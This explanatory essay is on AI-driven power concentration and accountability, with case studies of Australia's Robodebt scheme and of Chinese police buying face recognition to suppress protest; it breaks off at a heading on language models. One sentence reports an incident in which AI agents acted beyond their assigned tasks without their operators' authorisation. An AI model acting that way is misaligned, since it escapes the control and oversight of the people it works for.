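# How AI can concentrate power, and how the people who control it can be held to account

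## Power, accountability, and why rulers have needed other people

Artificial intelligence can concentrate power by letting a small group do things that used to require the help of many people. A government that wants to watch a population, cut off benefits or break up a protest has always had to hire people to do it, and some of those people have stalled, leaked information or refused. Software does none of these things unless someone builds it to. Researchers and AI companies now treat this as a separate risk from the better-known one that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended, though most of the reasoning behind it is older than computers.

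### Terms

Power here means the ability to get others to do, accept or undergo what they would not have chosen. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use a wider definition, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. The narrower definition keeps the focus on the people subject to power. Under it, a tax office that can seize someone's wages has power over that person, but an engineer does not have power just because she can build a bridge she wants.

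Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people make the decisions that bind many others. Power has never been shared equally, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. But power could still become much more concentrated. According to the charity's *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

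Some concentration of power is proper. Winning an election gives a few people power over many, and selling a better product does the same on a smaller scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes a test for telling proper concentration from improper. Anthropic asks whether someone gained the power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can still check it, and whether the person acted openly.

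Entrenchment means making existing power harder to remove, by law, force, money or control of information. A president can entrench himself by law if he postpones an election indefinitely, or by money and control of information if he buys up the television stations. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for an AI-driven order that disempowers most people and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. No government or company has come near that, but a shift of power can do serious damage long before it reaches that point.

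Accountability is the term that needs the most care, because people use it for anything from honesty to punishment. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses it narrowly, for a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. That yields four questions for any case in which someone uses AI on other people:

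1. Who must answer? It should be a person or a body, and AI makes this harder than it sounds, since an official can point to the supplier and the supplier can point to the official's instructions. The useful place to look is the controller, meaning whoever decides what the system is built, instructed or permitted to do.
2. To whom? A court, a legislature, a board, voters.
3. With what information? A forum that cannot see the records, or cannot make sense of them, is guessing.
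4. Under what sanction? Dismissal, a fine, an injunction, defeat at the polls.

An arrangement can meet three of these conditions and still fail. For example, if a city council receives every arrest record and can question the police chief, but cannot discipline or remove him, it can do little more than complain.

Accountability takes two broad forms. Vertical accountability is to the public, chiefly through elections, protest and the press. Horizontal accountability is to other institutions, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and inspectors. Each depends on the other. Voters rarely learn of a hidden abuse unless an auditor or a reporter uncovers it, and an auditor whom the government can dismiss at will needs voters who would object.

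Both kinds also depend on subordinates being willing to refuse orders, which neither definition mentions. A court has no soldiers, so when it orders a minister to stop, it relies on officials to obey it rather than the minister. Their refusal is not accountability in Bovens's sense, since the minister owes them no explanation, but much accountability would be ineffective without it.

### The argument from cooperation

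Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Rulers need soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions and taxpayers to fund both.
2. These people can refuse.
3. Refusal, or the expectation of it, limits what rulers try to do.
4. AI that does the work of these people leaves rulers with fewer people to persuade, and so weakens the limit.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so those who govern have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves the general advantage, that it has a right to rule, and that property is secure under it. He treated fear and reward as secondary. A tyrant whom nobody supported would have only his own strength, and could frighten very few people with it.

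Hume applied this to despots as well. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

Dean Ball supplied the fourth step in August 2026 in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay on the website of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ball (2026) wrote that political and military power has depended on labour: soldiers and police, a large bureaucracy, and taxes from people who had to be willing to pay. Autonomous weapons may let a state project force without cooperative soldiers, data centres may supply its revenue, and software may run much of the bureaucracy. The people would then have little or no bargaining power, and he thinks this could happen while they still voted.

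Ball also quotes Hume, but adds a word in brackets, so that rulers have nothing to support them but "[popular]" opinion. That makes Hume sound more democratic than he was. In his passage about the sultan, the subjects' opinion hardly matters compared with the guards'. Hume's original wording suits the argument about AI better. Many rulers have managed without the public's goodwill, but Hume claimed that none could manage without the goodwill of the people holding the weapons, and autonomous weapons might end that dependence.

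Ball's job is relevant to how one reads his essay. He heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which covers the company's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance, as Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Before that he co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The essay carries a notice that the views are his own. He writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy, which one might not expect from someone in his position. Still, most of his detail concerns the state's need for people, and the same reasoning applies to a company whose staff can object, resign or talk to reporters.

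Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had made the argument in its constitution seven months earlier. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic's answer is to train its models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even when the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. That would restore a form of the check that human refusal provided, but it leaves Anthropic to decide what its models refuse.

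The first premise seems well supported. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) reports that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed around 90,000 people towards the end and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million. That is about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants.

The same numbers complicate the third premise, because some 280,000 people did cooperate. The need for willing people made mass surveillance harder, but not impossible. Anthropic qualifies its claim accordingly, saying the check works when "enough" people refuse to go along with "clearly" illegitimate actions. Most abuses of power are not clear to a clerk who handles one file out of thousands. The premise holds for flagrant abuses and in the sense that needing many people makes abuse harder, but officials in the past did not reliably stand in the way.

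The fourth premise can hold with less automation than Ball's picture of automated armies suggests, because machines don't have to replace a whole profession. If one officer in ten would carry out a certain order, a tool that makes each officer ten times as productive would let the ruler keep only the willing officers and still get the same amount of work done.

That is why non-superhuman AI is enough to concentrate power. Non-superhuman AI does not broadly exceed the ablest people, though it may beat them at particular tasks, and it depends on people to deploy it. It can still be very capable. In late 2026 the leading models outscore most people on many tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But people still have to buy the computing power, connect the model to a benefits database or a camera network, grant it permissions and give its output legal effect. Each of these people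 could in principle refuse, but there are far fewer of them than there were clerks and constables.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with software would still face two constraints. First, the ruler would depend on the companies that supply AI chips. Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Second, anyone planning to seize power with AI would have reason to question whether it would obey them. Ball himself mentions the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents acted beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not authorised.

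### Counting essential supporters

In political science, selectorate theory models how much people gain when a ruler depends on them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published it at book length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). An earlier outline, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), describes every political system by two numbers, the sizes of its selectorate and its winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler cannot do without. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and his own clan.

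Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend. Shared among 500 essential supporters, that comes to 2 each. Shared among 10, it comes to 100 each. The ruler could instead spend the money on roads and clinics worth 5 units to every inhabitant. The 500 would prefer that, and everyone outside the coalition would benefit too, but the 10 would much prefer the cash. Whatever their character, rulers therefore tend to provide public goods when their coalition is large and private favours when it is small.

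Small coalitions are also cheaper to keep loyal, for a reason that the division alone does not show. A rival can promise the whole budget to those who defect, but only for the moment. Once in office he picks his own supporters, and a defector's chance of a lasting place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write this down formally. In a stripped-down version with private payments only, where supporters value every unit equally, the least a ruler must pay each supporter per year is

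z = (B / W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

where B is the budget, W the winning coalition, S the selectorate, and δ the weight that people put on next year's payment relative to this year's. With B at 1,000 and δ at 0.9, the results are:

| Essential supporters (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.36 | 182 |
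| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10.1 | 101 |
| 10 | 12 | 83% | 40 | 400 |

With ten supporters drawn from a pool of a thousand, the ruler buys loyalty for about a tenth of the budget and keeps the rest. Each of the ten lives far better than any of the 500 and has far more to lose by leaving.

The bottom row is the most relevant to AI. It also has ten supporters, but only twelve people could fill the ten places, so a defector will probably find a place under the next ruler and can demand a lot from the current one. If AI replaces an army but leaves the ruler dependent on a dozen engineers whom nobody else can replace, those engineers have strong bargaining power. They have almost none if any competent technician, or AI itself, can do their work. Stead and Hobbs expect AI to weaken the ruling coalition itself, by which they mean generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials in a state, and boards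 and senior executives in a company. In the model, this happens only if these people become easy to replace.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, re-ran the book's main statistical tests and found that its method of controlling for democracy was equivalent to not controlling for it at all. When they corrected the error, 33 of the 70 reported effects of coalition size either lost statistical significance or reversed. For example, the book had found that government spending rose with coalition size, but the corrected tests showed that it fell. The claim that coalition size explains most of what is good about democracy therefore no longer holds, though the arithmetic of dividing a budget still does. The model is more useful as an account of incentives than as an empirical law.

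### Whether AI strengthens citizens too

The main objection to this line of thought is that citizens get AI too. Lionel Page argues that it could shift the balance of power in their favour by helping them check a politician's claim against the evidence, or against what the same politician said three years ago, which used to take time and expertise that few people had. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI models to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. He also cites Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists built in 2016 to search the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. AI may also help citizens organise. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could make it easier to gather people's preferences and allow more direct democracy.

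The effect is real but so far smaller than it sounds. In the experiment, the gains from AI were comparable to those from an ordinary internet search, which citizens have had for decades. Rosie does something that volunteers could hardly do by hand, but it helps with only the third of the four questions about accountability, information. A legislator whose restaurant bill is flagged faces consequences only if a prosecutor, a party or the voters act on it.

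The disagreement is over whether citizens mostly lack knowledge or leverage. If they mostly lack knowledge, cheap AI is very good news. But if governments have listened to people because they needed their work, taxes and obedience, then a public that is no longer needed is in a weak position, however well informed it is. Page's own case depends on models serving the individual who uses them, with competition and transparency keeping AI companies from slanting the answers. He also describes the opposite case, in which a state assigns an AI agent to every citizen and gets the Stasi's coverage at a fraction of the cost.

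### Three routes, and the economic one in full

80,000 Hours describes three routes by which AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power. People could use AI to seize existing institutions, and the research organisation Forethought has studied the most drastic version, a coup with hardly any human accomplices. They could also use it to grow so rich that institutions no longer constrain them. Finally, secrecy, the speed of change, slanted AI advisers or mass persuasion could leave the public unable to understand events or act together. These routes reinforce one another, since money buys influence over institutions and a confused public is less likely to object.

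The economic route is the least dramatic and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Employers worldwide pay roughly $50 trillion a year for human labour, about half of world output. If AI systems come to do much of that work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the systems. Wages fall, in the extreme case permanently to very low levels, and strikes lose their force because employers no longer need the strikers' work. Human work could also gain value for a time, if the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Forecasts of the timing are unreliable. In one survey, AI researchers gave two dates 69 years apart for nearly the same question. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that machines would have automated every occupation by 2116.

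The political part follows from the tax base. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, which is that such people produce more and pay more tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write a government's revenue as

R + N × r × f(g)

where N is the number of taxpayers, r the tax rate and f(g) what each of them produces, which rises with the public goods g that the government provides. R is revenue that arrives whatever the population does, such as oil income or foreign aid. Public goods cost money, and some of them, like a free press and freedom of assembly, make it easier for people to organise against the government. A ruler who lives off the second term puts up with that because the same goods raise revenue. If AI firms pay most of the taxes, R is large, the second term shrinks, and the selfish reason goes with it. Elections may continue. But the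 handful of firms that fund the state have become its essential supporters, and 80,000 Hours expects governments in that position to cater mainly to them. When the drift ends with people in general losing influence to AI systems, researchers call it gradual disempowerment.

Oil and aid offer a partial test. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, focusing on governments facing growing unrest. Where the winning coalition was smallest, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of the economy was associated with a fall, five years later, of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the public goods that help people organise. Where the coalition was large, they found no significant effect. Their estimates were similar when they replaced coalition size with a standard democracy index, so the result does not depend on the measure that Clarke and Stone criticised. The finding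 for large coalitions suggests that established democracies could receive substantial AI revenue without becoming more repressive. But the comparison is limited, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and police, and an automated state might not.

In a more extreme version of the same route, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours calls this quite speculative and says the actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up the gains from trade, keep its technology from leaking, and not mind that a faction within it might later do the same to it.

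## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the officials behind it

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to claim money back from people on welfare. The simple program matched tax records against welfare records, did some arithmetic, and did not learn from the results. Yet officials used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without legal basis, and to collect about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when he approved the first settlement with the victims.

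### Income averaging

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, used tax office income figures that covered longer periods. The system divided each total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the system flagged a possible overpayment.

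In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is A$19,500, which averages out at A$750 a fortnight. Suppose a recipient may earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that. On her real earnings she was entitled to the full benefit. On the averaged earnings, the overpayment is

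(750 − 150) × 0.50 = A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 over 13 fortnights.

She owes nothing, but the system reports a debt of A$3,900. It used the correct yearly total, and the error comes entirely from assuming she earned that money evenly across the year. Averaging gives the correct answer for someone whose pay never changes. But as Murphy pointed out, many people on welfare do casual or intermittent work, and he thought this should have been obvious to the officials in charge. Some people who received demands did owe money, and for some of them a later calculation from actual earnings produced a debt at least as large as the sum already collected.

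The department made its wrong estimates more harmful by asking recipients to explain discrepancies instead of investigating them itself. If recipients did not send enough information, the department declared a debt and collected it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, sometimes through private debt collectors. This moved the burden of proof from the government to recipients, who might need payslips from jobs they had left long before. The New Daily (2023) reported that Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that recipients were not obliged to supply payslips to avoid a debt. One Melbourne woman, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

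Officials had used income averaging before, but Robodebt made it the automatic default. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister, calls averaging a longstanding practice in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). LSJ reported that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, which exceeded the roughly 13,000 decisions the appeals tribunal made in a year.

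The argument from cooperation applies here in a mild form. A clerk who works out a debt by hand may notice that the person had no job in the months it covers, and ask a colleague or complain to a manager. Robodebt removed many of these chances to notice and object. It used two sets of records that the government already held, far fewer than the US federal data systems that a team of officials sought to open up in 2025.

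### How the scheme survived five years of warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, devoted part of its report to the checks that might have stopped the scheme: the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about government), and the information commissioner's office.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A February 2015 memo to ministers therefore said that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the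 way the government assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the plan, and the May budget counted on savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of welfare measures that included it. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second settlement, quotes the Royal Commission's account of these events in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

The Social Services lawyers had not changed their minds about income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew it would be central.

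From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, as the minister Shorten told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney ruled several times that the government could not enforce these debts. In his experience the department quickly appealed any ruling that threatened a major policy, but it never appealed these. An appeal would have moved the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made the findings public. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key 2017 ruling, and that a branch of 40 people could not read every tribunal decision.

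The Ombudsman opened an investigation in 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response. In the second response, she claimed that the old advice no longer applied because Human Services had since changed the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she did both to mislead.

Alan Tudge became human services minister in February 2016. When newspapers reported hardship among people with Robodebts, he used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Royal Commission, in a passage Beach quotes, judged this an abuse of his power, made worse because many of the people concerned depended on his department for their livelihood.

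### The settlements and the inquiry

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone. It also conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, that her debt had no lawful basis. A class action on behalf of everyone affected began on 19 November, and in 2020 the government began refunding what it had collected. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in parliament for the distress without admitting legal liability.

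Murphy approved the first settlement on 11 June 2021, under which the government agreed to pay A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, including legal costs. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a blunder over a conspiracy as the explanation.

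That judgement was based on the documents available at the time, and thousands more became public after the 2022 election. The Labor Party had promised a Royal Commission during the campaign, and it set one up that August after winning. The commission's report of 7 July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The victims' lawyers had never seen many of the documents that the inquiry published.

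The documents made possible a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by acting unlawfully while knowing of, or not caring about, both the illegality and the risk of harm. In September 2024 two victims applied to reopen the 2021 settlement on this ground, and a year later the government settled again. Attorney-General Rowland wrote in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the new settlement would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history.

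Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million for administration. The company that financed the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment can't be much above A$3,500. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without further proof, and those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Beach also admitted a new group of claimants: people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. He wrote that many deaths connected with the scheme had been documented.

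### Who suffered personal consequences

The cost of Robodebt comes out of the public budget, and the officials behind the scheme did not pay any of it. The New Daily (2025) put the total liability at nearly A$2.43 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion that the welfare package was supposed to save, though most of that liability is revenue from debts that nobody owed.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that had only just opened. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The NACC's inspector later faulted the way it made that decision, and in April 2025 the NACC began an investigation after all. Its head took no part, according to the NACC's *NACC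 publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

On 11 March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people it investigated had not. Those findings still stand in October. The public had not known until then that the six were Morrison and five officials, as Monash Lens reported in *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption commission blamed his failure to spot the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

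Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face a criminal trial on the commission's findings. The commission can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot legally use those answers against them. Withnell, for example, admitted to the commission that he had drafted the misleading changes and had always known that the plan involved averaging. The commission concluded that without those admissions, a criminal court would be left with reasonable doubt. It therefore did not refer either of them to prosecutors. In terms of Bovens's four questions, the way the commission obtained the information prevented a criminal sanction.

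The hearings were also private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this, saying that the anti-corruption body in New South Wales questions politicians in public and that courts have still convicted several of them afterwards.

Other officials faced discipline, but sanctions applied only to those still in the public service. By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found breaches of duty by four serving and three former officials. The sanctions ranged from a reprimand to demotion. Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services when the scheme began, later headed the foreign affairs department and resigned from the public service shortly after the Royal Commission reported. Her successor, Renée Leon, left in 2020 and became head of a university. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that Leon had breached the Public Service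 Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. No minister lost office over the scheme while it was running.

This record is uneven in large part because many people each contributed to the scheme, which made it hard to show that any one of them had knowingly done the whole wrong. Morrison could point to his departments, and Social Services could point to assurances from Human Services. Human Services had brought in the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with operational problems, and used outside firms to collect the debts. The software produced figures that no individual official had to defend, and the department could treat a recipient who did not reply as responsible for her own debt.

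*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that opaque systems, the volume of decisions and barriers to access can together overwhelm oversight. Robodebt had the volume and the barriers, but its arithmetic was not opaque, since anyone could have checked it with a calculator. People hid the legal advice and the tribunal's rulings, so requiring software to be explainable would have helped very little.

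### Whether the courts worked

There is a reasonable case that Australia's institutions held the government to account over Robodebt. The government abandoned income averaging once it had to defend the method in the Federal Court, the victims got their money back, and a second settlement followed when new evidence emerged. Many countries would have done less, but the problem is how long the process took.

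| Event | Date | Years since the 2014 legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops averaging | November 2019 | 5 |
| Refunds begin | mid-2020 | 5½ |
| First settlement paid out | 2022 | about 8 |
| Royal Commission reports | July 2023 | 8½ |
| Fixed payments from the second settlement | October 2026 to March 2027 | about 12 |
| Individually assessed payments begin | mid-2028 | 13½ |

The last two dates are expected dates from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Such delay is itself a failure of accountability, because the harm continues while the forum deliberates. In Beach's view, the illegality had certainly become clear by 2017, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years. A refund three years later is of limited help to a family that cannot pay its rent, and a payment in 2028 cannot undo a death. Meanwhile, the officials had moved to other posts or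 retired.

Individual appeals could not have prevented this, however well the tribunal decided them. A recipient who won had her debt cancelled, but the department could keep using the same method on everyone else, and she had no way of knowing that others had won on the same ground. People who never appealed, perhaps because they assumed the government's sums were right, were not in the tribunal's records. Only the department could see all the cases together, and it did not want to draw attention to them. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish significant rulings and bring them to the departments' attention. The government accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but two years after the report a national welfare charity complained that it had not carried them all out, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two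 years on*.

The class action brought isolated cases together, but it did not reveal what officials had known. That required an inquiry with the power to compel documents, and a change of government to set one up. If the coalition had won in 2022, the A$112 million settlement would probably have ended the matter. The second settlement also came before trial, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was strong from 2017 onwards, but he was assessing a settlement, and the officials had not had the chance to answer the claim in court.

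In the Netherlands, the courts did worse than in Australia, but politicians faced greater consequences, at least briefly. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded all the money back over a small paperwork error. It chose whom to check using a risk-scoring system that, unlike Robodebt, learned from past cases. The system treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, though an election was already due that March. Rutte's party came first, and in January 2022 he formed a new government with the same four parties.

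## Face recognition and the prevention of protest in China

People in China cannot vote out the Communist Party, so protest is one of their few ways to put pressure on officials. Local governments try hard to prevent protests, and for more than a decade they have bought face recognition software to help. The software compares faces on camera with stored photographs, so police can identify who attended a protest or follow a suspect around a city. It can also deter people from protesting if they expect to be recognised.

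The police bought much of this software through published contracts. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues (2023) used those contracts to estimate how much difference the software made. They call their results the first direct evidence on the political consequences of AI. This is still the best-measured case of AI helping an established ruler stay in power.

### From unrest to purchases

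The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, which they sorted into protests, demands and threats. To identify purchases, they matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

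They then compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 contracts against an average of 1.7. Unrest is very unevenly spread, so a rise of one standard deviation is a large outbreak of about 18 events, compared with an average of 2.4 per prefecture each quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest rose.

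Police purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just afterwards, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. But something else could have caused both, such as a change in the local economy that led to protests and also gave the police more money to spend.

To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can affect whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on whether police order software. They took 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, from 260 weather stations. Weather matters little on a day when nobody in China is protesting, but when there are protests elsewhere, a storm may determine whether one happens locally too. They therefore combined the weather with an indicator of unrest elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Then they tested whether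 police bought more software after the local unrest predicted by these combinations.

Police bought more face recognition after the predicted unrest, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is probably somewhat high. The procedure splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly, so the method relies heavily on the indicator for unrest elsewhere. Still, the estimates are all in the same direction, and the evidence that unrest causes police to buy face recognition is strong.

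### From purchases to less unrest

Whether the software works is harder to establish. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned more of the software. Leaving out the terms that adjust for place and time, and a very small one for the stock of software alone, their main estimate is

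unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × stock

where "weather" is how favourable conditions are to unrest, "stock" is how much face recognition the local police have already bought, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. With an average stock, the second term is zero, and a one-point improvement in the weather raises unrest by 0.92. With a stock one point above average, the same weather raises it by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less. Where police had built up both software and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference.

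This result is weaker than the one about purchases. The weather varies almost at random, but police chose where to build up their stock of software. In two of the four versions of the estimate, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

The economists tested some other explanations. Face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Past unrest did not explain the result, and adjusting for police recruitment barely changed it. But police who invest in software may also recruit more informants or detain more organisers, which would not appear in contracts for software and cameras.

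The design also cannot show whether people protested less because they had fewer grievances or because they expected a camera to identify them. The second seems much more likely, since face recognition does nothing about unpaid wages or seized land. A drop in news coverage of protests would look like a drop in protests too. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that they get similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

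The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially intensive, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the police contracts. The economists say their findings do not mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

One of their smaller findings bears directly on the argument from cooperation. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. A patrol officer may know the people in a crowd and pretend not to recognise them, whereas a desk officer sees a list of matches. Police were still needed, and the finding covers only new recruits, but it is among the few pieces of statistical evidence that AI lets a government keep control with fewer people on the street.

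### The feedback loop

Beraja and colleagues also studied how the contracts affected the suppliers. They followed firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, though they infer the motive from the timing.

Over the next two years, these firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Around five of the extra products were for commercial customers. A police contract can pay for development and give a firm access to huge numbers of images, which it can use to improve its software for shops as well as for the police. The firms were also about three times as likely to start exporting, though from a very low base.

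Together, the findings suggest a loop:

1. Unrest breaks out, and the local police buy face recognition.
2. The software, especially with good cameras, reduces later unrest.
3. The suppliers use the money and data to develop more products.
4. Police have better tools to buy the next time.

The evidence for the third step is fairly good, but it depends partly on how the firms are compared. Firms with police contracts produced nearly 10 more products than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar levels of unrest. When the economists adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference fell to four products and was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather. The fourth step is an inference, because the economists did not test whether later versions were better at preventing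 protest. They counted new products and major upgrades, most of which they regard as small advances.

An autocracy may also damage the research it pays for. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs the benefit of surveillance data against the harm that censorship and surveillance may do to innovation. Face recognition is a favourable case for the loop because firms don't need free political discussion to match faces. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts held back other face recognition firms, but they could not measure harm to other kinds of AI.

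### Language models in censorship and policing

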